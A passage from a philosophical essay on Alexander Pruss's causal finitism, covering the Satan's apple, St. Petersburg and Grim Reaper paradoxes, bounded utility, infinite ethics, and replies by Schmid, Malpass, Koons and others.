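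In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) point out that this Eve closely resembles someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Philosophers often use a money pump to argue that such preferences are irrational. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the person welcomes but which together leave them poorer. It works on Eve too, although her preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that if binding and the other proposed remedies fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

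Causal finitism gives a shorter answer. Whoever enforces the rule has to find out whether Eve took infinitely many pieces, and no finite number of her choices can settle that, because changing finitely many of them would not change whether the total is infinite. The expulsion would therefore depend on infinitely many choices, which causal finitism rules out. Pruss discusses Satan's apple in the fifth chapter of *Infinity, Causation, and Paradox*, and it fits the book's general diagnosis that such paradoxes arise when infinitely many items act on one output.

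This answer doesn't cover the version in which Eve decides all at once. She could announce that she will take every piece, and God could expel her for the announcement, which is a single cause. That limit is an inference from the thesis, and it does causal finitism little harm, because Arntzenius and colleagues can already explain what goes wrong in that version. In the piece-by-piece version, they have to say that a perfectly rational Eve gets herself expelled, while a causal finitist doesn't have to say this.

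Binding does not help with the puzzle in Bacon's *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (2011), which describes two games in which a player can respond rationally to any one choice but not to all of them. One resembles the coin-guessing game against an opponent who reverses every guess, and the other has the structure of the Grim Reaper story. In a simple version of the second game, you say yes or no at 1/*n* hours after noon, for every positive whole number *n*. You win a round if you say yes when all your earlier answers were no, or no when at least one of them was yes.

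You can easily win any single round, since you know your earlier answers. But to win them all, you would have to say yes exactly when you had never said yes before, and, as with the reapers, a series with no first member can't follow that rule. No plan wins every round, so being able to stick to a plan wouldn't help. Bacon concludes that rationality can require a certain response at each point without requiring it at all of them together. A causal finitist can avoid that odd result, because each answer would be a response to infinitely many earlier ones, which causal finitism rules out.

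Another story from Arntzenius and colleagues resembles Satan's apple, but causal finitism does not rule it out. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. As the man comes out of Hell, God offers to add two more days in Heaven if he goes back for one more day first. He accepts, and God makes the same offer every evening after that. After a hundred deals he has earned 200 days in Heaven, but he keeps accepting, so he spends eternity in Hell.

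Each of the man's days in Hell results from finitely many deals. The whole endless series of days makes the story a disaster, and nothing comes after that series for it to cause. So a causal finitist who allows an endless future, as Pruss does, has to allow this story too. Arntzenius and colleagues say instead that the man went wrong by ignoring which offers he would accept later, and that we can't say what he should have done until we know what God does if he refuses.

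### The St. Petersburg game

You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If *n* tails came first, you win 2ⁿ units of something good, such as days of fun. The standard theory of choice tells you to rank options by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If every day of fun has a utility of 1, the game is worth

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + … = ∞.

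So you should give up any finite amount to play, although half the time you will win a single day.

If the game stops after *N* tosses, and you get nothing when none of them is heads, only the first *N* terms remain, so the game is worth *N*/2 days. With a cap of 40 tosses it is worth 20 days, even though the top prize is over 500 billion days.

Causal finitism doesn't rule out either game, because every prize depends on finitely many tosses. A prize of 1,024 days, for example, depends on eleven tosses, ten tails followed by a head. The coin could, with probability zero, never land heads, but then the tossing would go on forever and no prize would follow.

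*Fun with St Petersburg* (Pruss 2017) shows how someone could use games like this one to take people's money. Suppose you and Pruss each play separately and collect your winnings. He then offers you a deal in which you give him everything you won plus a million dollars, and toss a hundred coins. If they all land heads, he gives you one percent of what he won. Your winnings are finite, but as far as you know, his have an infinite expected value, and so does a tiny chance of getting one percent of them. So it seems you should accept.

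In a team version of the game, you play with Delenn, and Pruss plays with Garibaldi. The house runs the game twice and gives one prize to both Pruss and Delenn and the other to both you and Garibaldi. In separate rooms, Pruss makes you his offer and Garibaldi makes Delenn the same one. You both accept. Almost every time, your team loses all its winnings plus two million dollars, and the other team gets all of it. Pruss writes, "I don't see a way to use Causal Finitism to solve this paradox."

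A reader suggested that the game might count as causally infinite after all, since tossing all the coins at once would require infinitely many of them. But the same reader noticed that a single biased die with infinitely many faces could replace the coins. Pruss's post already has a similar example, in which someone picks a number *x* at random between 0 and 1 and you win 1/*x*.

In the comments Pruss also worked out a version with a certain loss. The house gives you *A* dollars and Delenn *B* dollars, from separate games. It then offers to pay each of you the amount the other won, in return for twice your own winnings plus a dollar. If you both accept, your team ends up exactly $2 poorer than when it started. To avoid this result, Pruss suggested that it isn't clear you should accept, because once you allow for Delenn's choice, accepting and refusing both seem to have infinite expected value.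 This doesn't seem to work, because whatever Delenn does, your accepting changes the team's total by *B* − 2*A* − 1. You know *A*, and the expected value of *B* is infinite, so accepting still looks infinitely better. The same reader raised a stronger objection, that you would need unlimited savings to be sure you could pay.

The reader's remedy was to settle on a policy before seeing your winnings, such as accepting only if you have won less than some fixed amount. This is a form of binding, which Arntzenius and colleagues recommend for a similar case. Two friends who share their gains sit in separate rooms with different lottery tickets, and each can pay a cent to switch. Whatever a friend's ticket is worth, switching has a positive expected gain, but if both switch, they lose two cents for certain. Arntzenius and colleagues think that neither friend is irrational and that the two lack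 an agreement they can't break.

One person can get into the same trouble alone. In another of their stories, taken from McGee, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers you a series of bets. Bet 1 pays $3 if tails first comes on toss 1. Bet 2 loses $4 in that case and pays $9 if tails first comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it first comes on toss 3, and so on. Each bet has a positive expected value (for bet 2 it is ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4, or 25 cents), but if you take them all, you are sure to lose a dollar. If tails first comes on toss 2, for example, you gain $9 on bet 2 and lose $10 on bet 3.

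Causal finitism need not rule out taking infinitely many bets. Only two of the bets affect what you owe, or only bet 1 if the coin never lands tails, and you could accept the whole series with a single word.

### The price of a ceiling on value

Pruss later questioned whether infinity causes the game's strangeness. In *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?* (2023), he observes that if the game's value is infinite, it seems worth enduring a decade of torture to play. That is hard to believe, but a game with a high enough cap on the number of tosses would also be worth the torture. Suppose the torture is as bad as ten million days of fun are good. Then you should accept it to play a game capped at slightly more than 20 million tosses, even though your chance of winning at least ten million days is about one in 17 million. Everything in this game is finite, so no form of causal finitism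 can help.

Pruss takes this to support the philosopher Bradley Monton's view that we should neglect small probabilities. The rule needs a more complicated form, as Pruss agrees, because we can make any outcome improbable by describing it in enough detail. If you are going to receive a random sum of up to ten billion dollars, each exact amount, to the cent, has a chance of only one in a trillion, but you shouldn't ignore them all.

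The uncapped game is also better than each of its possible results, since each result is finite and the game's expected value is infinite. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, in *Infinite Prospects* (2021), argue that preferences like this are irrational, or at least as irrational as breaking the basic axioms of expected utility theory. Their argument can be illustrated with a ticket for a St. Petersburg game that someone has already played. You don't know the result, and you will hear it unless you pay $50.

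If you hear the result, you can then pay $100 to swap your ticket for one to a fresh game. You will want to, because whatever result you hear is finite. But before you heard it, your ticket was as good as a fresh one, and therefore better than a fresh one minus $100. So hearing the result is certain to lead you to make a trade you would have rejected at the start. You can avoid this by paying $50 to stay ignorant, or by refusing the swap even though you prefer it at that moment. The story needs only two ordinary runs of the game, so causal finitism does not rule it out.

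Someone who wants to keep expected utility theory can avoid these problems by capping utility. If nothing can be worth more than 2²⁰ units, roughly a million, the St. Petersburg game is worth only 11 units. The swaps then look bad to anyone who has already won more than 11 units.

But a ceiling also has problems. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living any longer is less than one in 10²¹.

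Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory recommends trading each ticket for the next until the last, as expected utility without a ceiling does if more happy years keep adding value. A timid theory at some point recommends turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, as a theory with a ceiling on utility does once the stakes get close to it. An intransitive theory prefers each ticket to the one before but not the last to the first.

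Arntzenius and colleagues think that a ceiling also rules out preferences that seem perfectly reasonable. Their example is Methuselah. For any probability *p* above zero, there is some number of extra years such that he would rather have a chance *p* of getting them than a dollar for certain. Those years must then be worth more than 1/*p* times as much to him as the dollar. As *p* shrinks, 1/*p* grows without limit, so no ceiling can fit his preferences.

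Pruss would rather give up the link between how valuable outcomes are and how we should gamble on them than accept a ceiling on value. In reply to a reader who defended such a ceiling, he said that rescuing two drowning people is obviously twice as valuable as rescuing one, but that it isn't obvious that we should be indifferent between a 50% chance of rescuing two and a certainty of rescuing one. If those judgments are separate, value can increase without limit while small chances of it count for less than expected utility theory implies.

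Bounding utility wouldn't help Eve, because only one apple and one Garden are at stake. So bounded utility and causal finitism deal with different problems, and someone who accepts causal finitism still has to choose between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity.

### Infinitely many people

Arntzenius and colleagues show that strange sums can arise even when each individual's stake is finite. In one example, infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Friend 1 gives $1 to friend 0, friend 2 gives $2 to friend 1, and so on. Everyone ends up a dollar richer, although no new money has been added. Each friend's gain depends on one or two payments.

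Sums like these cause trouble for any moral theory that judges a world by its total value. Bostrom notes in *Infinite Ethics* that, according to modern cosmology, the world might well contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Suppose infinitely many planets each have one person at a welfare of +1 and one at −1, and you cure one of the unhappy people, who rises to +1. The world still contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad, because adding or removing a finite amount leaves an infinite one unchanged. By this reckoning you have not improved the world, and you would not have made it worse by torturing the patient instead. This result is called infinitarian paralysis.

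Causal finitism doesn't rule out this case. The people on each planet can have their own short causal histories, and your cure has finitely many causes and affects one person. Nothing has to add up the welfare of the whole world, so no event depends on all of it. The same is true if the infinitely many people live one after another in an endless future, since each generation has only finitely many before it. Causal finitism would exclude only an infinite chain of past generations.

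These are inferences from the thesis, but Pruss's own examples support them. In a post of 2 May, Pruss (2025) imagines a machine writing out equations forever in a world with infinite space and an infinite future, and he treats that world as compatible with causal finitism. Full finitism would rule out that world and also remove infinitarian paralysis, but Pruss rejects full finitism.

A more promising approach is to look only at what an act changes. In the case of the planets, the two possible worlds are the same except for one patient, who is two units better off in one of them. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that there are reasonable prospects for extending theories based on total welfare in this way. Many of these extensions imply that if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. Bostrom is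 less optimistic, and thinks that attempts to repair such theories work only partly and have severe side effects. One is "fanaticism", in which even a minute chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite good.

Tarsney and Wilkinson also admit an exception for improbable but possible physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects on the far future, and they regard the resulting problems as unresolved. Causal finitism doesn't exclude those scenarios, because it lets one cause have infinitely many effects. An act today might make life one unit better in every odd-numbered century from now on and one unit worse in every even-numbered one. Each of those effects could have a finite causal history, but the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … doesn't converge.

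## Whether the Grim Reaper paradox needs causal finitism, the dispute since 2005

Causal finitism would explain why the Grim Reaper story is impossible, but logic alone may be enough.

### Two conditions that clash

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel reduced Benardete's stories to two conditions. Schmid and Malpass state them for any items arranged in a line, where *E* is whatever the items might do, such as killing Fred:

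1. The line has no first item.
2. *E* happens at an item if and only if it happens at no item before it.

No line can meet both conditions, because the reasoning about Fred's killer applies to every line. If *E* happens at some item, it happens at no earlier item. But there is an earlier item, and *E* happens nowhere before that one either, so condition 2 requires *E* to happen at the earlier item, which is a contradiction. If *E* happens at no item, condition 2 requires it to happen at every item.

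The proof doesn't involve causes, times or reapers. According to the unsatisfiable pair diagnosis, Benardete paradoxes are impossible because these two conditions contradict each other, and nothing more needs explaining. Schmid and Malpass think this is a better solution than causal finitism. It assumes less, since it doesn't rule out an infinite past or an endless chain of causes. It also covers more cases. For example, a story in which the reapers ignore Fred and each other, but their swings fit condition 2 by coincidence, is still contradictory, even though causal finitism doesn't apply because no swing affects another.

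The wider coverage may not be worth much, because nobody is tempted to think the coincidence could happen. If we write 1 for a reaper who swings and 0 for one who doesn't, independent reapers could produce any string of 1s and 0s, but no string without a beginning has a 1 exactly where there is no earlier 1. The puzzle comes from reapers who have the *power* to follow the rule and seem able to follow it whatever the others do.

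Schmid had argued for causal finitism in 2021 from other paradoxes, including the urns and a new version of Thomson's Lamp. If we group the infinitely many flips in pairs, each pair turns the lamp on and off again, so it should end up off. But if we set aside the first flip, which turns the lamp on, and pair up the rest, each pair turns it off and on again, so it should end up on. To get a contradiction, Schmid needs the principle that adding steps that change nothing, even infinitely many, leaves the lamp as it was. An opponent can reject that principle, but cannot dismiss the lamp just by citing Shackel's proof. Schmid and Malpass leave open which view is better all things considered.

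### Switches, bridges and dials

Pruss's main answer to the diagnosis was the argument from adjustable alarms. He argued that people free to reset the reapers' alarms could turn a harmless line of reapers into the paradoxical one unless some strange force stopped them. Rubio has two replies.

The first example is a lamp with two switches. If either switch is up, the lamp must be on, and if either is down, it must be off. Each switch should move freely, but nobody can put one up and the other down, because the lamp would then be both on and off. Rubio thinks this contradiction explains why the switches can't be set that way, without any metaphysical thesis.

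The lamp example shows a limit on causes, since two switches can't both move freely and each completely control the lamp, but it doesn't show that a lamp can't have two switches. Similarly, the reapers in an infinite line can't all be perfectly reliable if their dials move freely. Concluding that infinitely many reapers could never watch the same man requires a further step.

Rubio's second reply uses Pruss's argument to support full finitism. Suppose each reaper has another dial that selects its target. Causal finitism allows infinitely many reapers if each has a different target. But if the dials move freely, the tinkerers could point all of them at one target, which causal finitism forbids. By Pruss's reasoning, infinitely many reapers would then be impossible even with separate targets. This parody seems to succeed, because Pruss has to say that causal finitism rules out some settings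 of the target dials, and a critic can equally say that logic rules out some settings of the alarm dials.

Schmid and Malpass challenge the appeal to a strange force. In 1735 Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg without crossing one of them twice. Anyone who tries will fail, perhaps by giving up, but no strange force is at work. Suppose each bridge also has a demon who flips a coin and, if it lands heads, makes the walker cross that bridge exactly once. The demons can carry out any of the 128 combinations of results except all heads. Yet each coin could land heads whatever the others do, so by Pruss's reasoning they could all land heads. Pruss's opponents can therefore say about the tinkerers whatever he says about the demons.

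The Königsberg bridges differ from the reapers in a way that helps Pruss. Anyone who has crossed six of the bridges once each is standing on land that the seventh doesn't touch, so we can always point to the obstacle. No reaper meets an obstacle like that, because it finds Fred either alive or dead and can follow its orders in both cases. Schmid and Malpass answer that they don't have to say which reaper would fail, since many different mishaps would make the story consistent. Their answer is fair as a point of logic, but it leaves believers in infinite causal histories unable to say what would happen if the tinkerers tried.

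### Pruss's replies of April 2025

Pruss (2025), in *Grim Reapers and logical impossibility*, answers Rubio by denying that the story contradicts itself. Suppose each reaper finds Fred alive and kills him, and Fred then comes back to life, without any cause, before the next reaper's alarm. Every reaper has followed its orders, and nothing except a reaper has killed Fred. Pruss thinks uncaused revivals are impossible, but they aren't contradictory in the narrow logical sense. So anyone who says the story is impossible already relies on the metaphysical thesis that nothing happens without a cause.

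Pruss admits that this may not matter much, since he accepts that thesis himself. But he thinks the paradox still favours causal finitism, because causal finitism also explains why his other paradoxes are impossible, whereas the ban on uncaused events does not.

A reader objected that the ban on uncaused events is part of the set-up, since there is no paradox without it. Pruss disagreed, because he thinks the paradox is that setting some alarms would guarantee an uncaused event. He made the same point that day with reapers who each cut off one of Fred's toes if he has all ten. If there is no earliest alarm, it follows logically that Fred will regrow a toe infinitely many times.

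The reader is right about the logic, because the story usually stipulates that the dead stay dead, and this makes it contradictory again. But the tinkerers can't make that true by stipulating it. Someone who believes in uncaused events can let the tinkerers set the dials as they like and accept that Fred will revive or that the reapers will vanish. Anyone else has to say that those settings are impossible, and can no longer explain why by logic alone.

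Pruss had tried a different approach three days earlier, in a post called *Unreliable Grim Reapers*. Reaper *n* wakes 60/*n* minutes after 10:00, so Reaper 1 comes last, at 11:00. If Fred is alive, Reaper *n* swings at him, but the blow kills him only with probability 1/*n*. This story can end consistently. For example, Reaper 1 can kill Fred after all the others have missed. The chance that Reapers 2 to *N* all miss is

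½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*.

That is one in ten for *N* = 10 and one in a million for *N* = 1,000,000, so for the whole infinite line it is zero. It is also zero if we start from Reaper 3 or any other reaper. For the story to be consistent, all the reapers beyond some number must miss. Each way for that to happen has probability zero, so by countable additivity the probability that any of them happens is also zero, even though one of them has to happen.

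If the probability of a fatal blow is 1/*n*² instead, the chance that Reapers 2 to *N* all miss is

¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × … × (1 − 1/*N*²) = (*N* + 1)/2*N*,

which tends to ½. Reaper 1 then kills Fred with probability 1/2, Reaper 2 with probability 1/6, Reaper 3 with probability 1/12 and so on, and these add up to 1. So the story seems possible with 1/*n*² but not with 1/*n*. Pruss finds it counterintuitive that its possibility should depend on this.

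The blogger guardedacumen replied in *Grim Odds or Simple Sums?* that the boundary is just the ordinary one between infinite products that shrink to zero and those that don't. A reader of the blog imagined engineers with a button that could alter the scythes and move the odds across the boundary. It would be strange if they could never press it.

The boundary looks less arbitrary if the reapers draw lots in advance to decide whose blows would be fatal, because it then separates the cases that reproduce the original paradox from those that don't. If the *n*th reaper's chance of being fatal is 1/*n*, the expected number of fatal reapers is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite, and almost certainly infinitely many are fatal, as in the original paradox. If the chance is 1/*n*², the expected number is about 1.64, and almost certainly only finitely many are fatal, so one of them comes first.

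Still, this reply is stronger than the one about revivals. The 1/*n* story has consistent endings, so Shackel's two conditions don't rule it out without an extra rule about chance. A defender of the diagnosis could instead keep the story and give up countable additivity, as de Finetti did. But then each reaper has zero probability of killing Fred even though one of them is certain to, which is in effect an infinite lottery.

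### Copying reapers

Koons produces the paradox without dials, using a patchwork principle that lets us copy one possible reaper into every year of an infinite past. Schmid and Malpass object that the same principle would also let us copy one moment of agony billions of times. The result would be a possible world containing only pointless suffering, and they think a theist can't accept that such a world is possible. Koons (2022), in *Defending the Grim Reaper*, is not so sure that theists must call it impossible.

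The principle also lets us put the striking of a match next to a moment when a match fails to light. That is unacceptable to anyone who thinks causes make their effects inevitable unless something interferes. Schmid and Malpass conclude that the principle needs exceptions, including one for self-contradictory arrangements. The restricted principle would still imply that a glass and a pencil on a desk could swap places.

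This exception blocks Koons's argument, but one can escape any proof by contradiction by restricting a premise. It would be better to show that the principle fails in a finite case. Dana and Schmid, in *Grim Reaper Paradoxes and Patchwork Principles*, do this with light bulbs, each of which is on if and only if no bulb to its left is on. In a row of four, the leftmost is on and the others are off. They then copy one bulb sixteen times and join the copies in a ring, so that every bulb is to the left of every bulb, including itself. This arrangement is contradictory, because any bulb that is on must be off, and if all the bulbs are off, they must all be on.

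Since nobody would conclude that rings are impossible, either the patchwork principle is false or a copied bulb doesn't always behave as the original would. A causal finitist can reply that the ring is impossible for a separate reason, because each bulb would help to cause its own state. But then the patchwork principle needs an exception for causal loops, which makes it harder to reject Schmid and Malpass's exception.

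Oppy raises a similar doubt that also applies to Pruss. He asks whether a reaper that does what it is disposed to do in the original situation could fail to do so in the copied one. He argues that whether we have fully described the reapers' dispositions depends on whether causal finitism is true, so the reaper story can't settle whether causal finitism is true.

Linford and Malpass (2025), in *The Grim Reaper Argument is an argument for no one*, argue that no one can consistently accept all the premises of the version that aims to prove that time had a beginning. In their view, one premise is acceptable only to Humeans, who follow David Hume in denying necessary connections between distinct things, and another only to anti-Humeans, who accept such connections.

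Koons's version has such a tension. A Humean, who thinks that anything can go next to anything else, can accept free copying. But each copied reaper must also do what its powers require, and a Humean can allow it to stand idle beside a living Fred, just as the match can fail to light. An anti-Humean can insist that the reaper must act, but then can't copy things so freely. Pruss's dials seem less vulnerable, since they only require ordinary objects to make small movements.

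Dagher (2023), in *An inexplicably good argument for causal finitism*, tries to avoid the standard objections by borrowing from the philosophy of time travel. A time traveller who tries to kill her grandfather when he is a child is bound to fail, so something must foil her, such as a jammed gun. Dagher argues that infinite causal histories would make it possible for something to foil the reapers without explanation. Dagher can grant that the original story is contradictory, because the argument concerns what would happen if someone tried to make the story true. Its force depends on whether the failures lack an explanation. Euler's proof explains why every attempt to cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once fails, and a slip on a banana skin can explain one particular failure. Defenders of the unsatisfiable pair diagnosis will say that the reapers' failures can be explained in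 the same way.

### Reapers in an endless future

Schmid's *The End is Near* (2024) reverses the patchwork argument. There is one reaper for each day from tomorrow onwards, without end. God truthfully tells each reaper whether any later one will swing its scythe, and it swings if and only if none will. If Reaper 5 swings, no later reaper does, so Reaper 6 hears that none will swing after it and must swing itself, which is a contradiction. If no reaper ever swings, each hears that no later one will and must swing, which is also a contradiction. The endless series and the rule for swinging are Shackel's two conditions with time reversed.

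A single reaper who acts on one message from God seems possible, if God can reveal the future. An endless future has room for infinitely many such reapers, so the patchwork principle implies that an endless future is impossible. Pruss, however, accepts an endless future.

A causal finitist will answer that the story is impossible because each swing would depend on infinitely many later ones, but that an endless future is still possible. Schmid replies that God could decide in a single act what every reaper will do, and tell them. That would be one cause with infinitely many effects, which causal finitism allows.

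No pattern of swings fits the rule, so God can't choose one. But if that purely logical explanation is good enough here, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for Fred. Pruss could say that the tinkerers act separately, whereas God makes one decision and would notice the problem. But Schmid also has a version in which God and the reapers toss independent coins to decide whether to play their parts. The paradox then follows if the coins all land in favor of taking part, just as it follows from the tinkerers' separate choices.

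### What causal finitism costs

Schmid and Malpass also point to drawbacks of causal finitism. One example comes from Pruss. As an object falls, its position and velocity at each moment help cause its later positions. If time is continuous, infinitely many earlier moments contribute to where it is now. So a causal finitist has to say that time is discrete, or that causation happens in discrete steps even though time is continuous.

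Fields raise a similar problem in space. An electric field has a value at every point, and infinitely many of those values could contribute to what happens at one place. Schmid and Malpass quote Pruss's list of options: space could be discrete, fields could be unreal, fields could have no effects in empty space, or we could treat a field as a single whole instead of a separate cause at each point. An infinite past is also hard to reconcile with causal finitism, since each stage of the universe seems to help cause the next.

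Pruss (2025), in *Presentism, multiverses and discrete time*, has some sympathy for discrete time. He thinks that if time could have only one kind of structure, it would have to be a discrete one like that of the whole numbers. Philosophers since Zeno have argued for discrete time, but he knows of no argument that time must follow the real numbers. That makes discrete time easier to accept as a possibility, though it doesn't give physicists a discrete theory to replace the continuous ones they use.

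Causal finitism is easier to accept than a ban on infinite information in causal histories, which Pruss once considered. Today's exact temperature in Waco, Texas, depends on yesterday's exact temperatures elsewhere, each a number with infinitely many digits. Causal finitism allows this as long as there are finitely many causes. A ban on infinite information would make even multiplying by ¾ a problem. If a number starts 0.333, with more 3s after that, the product starts 0.24 or 0.25 depending on whether the number is below one third, and no finite number of 3s can show which.

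Pruss also welcomes the consequence that every causal history contains something uncaused, if such histories are finite and never circular. He thinks God is the best hypothesis about what a first cause would be. Causal finitism doesn't establish this by itself, because the first cause might be a physical event, and different events might have different first causes.

Pruss also argues for causal finitism from the existence of God. Suppose God made an infinite line of chickens, each the offspring of earlier ones. God couldn't have done so just by helping the chickens reproduce, since that would be "creating chickens by cooperating with chickens". Pruss finds the other accounts of God's role unconvincing too, though Thomas Aquinas thought God could create such a line. This argument gives no support to causal finitism for anyone who doesn't believe in God.

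### Keeping only the ban on chains

The argument about chickens and most of the trouble with physics concern endless chains. So one might adopt only the half of causal finitism that bans such chains, the position Pruss called "not crazy". The reapers would still be impossible, because what each one does depends on the one before, in a chain with no first member. Newton's universe with infinitely many stars would be possible again.

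But several paradoxes would return. Thomson's Lamp and the Littlewood-Ross urns each involve infinitely many steps but have a first step, so no chain of steps runs back forever. The robot could check infinitely many coins and run an infinite lottery, and the angel could look at infinitely many dice and announce a sequence. Eve could again lose her place in the Garden through infinitely many separate choices. The coin-guessing game might remain impossible because it needs an infinite past, but the dice game raises much the same problem without one.

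In a post of 4 December 2025, Pruss gave another argument that supports only the ban on endless chains. It treats all the hens in the endless line of hens and eggs as one scattered object and all the eggs as another. Part of the hens caused the eggs and part of the eggs caused the hens, which looks like a causal circle. A believer in endless chains can reply that no hen caused itself, and that the circle appears only when we lump the hens together.

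Dropping the ban on cooperation would gain little and would make the thesis depend heavily on the Grim Reaper paradox, where its opponents can already appeal to a plain contradiction.
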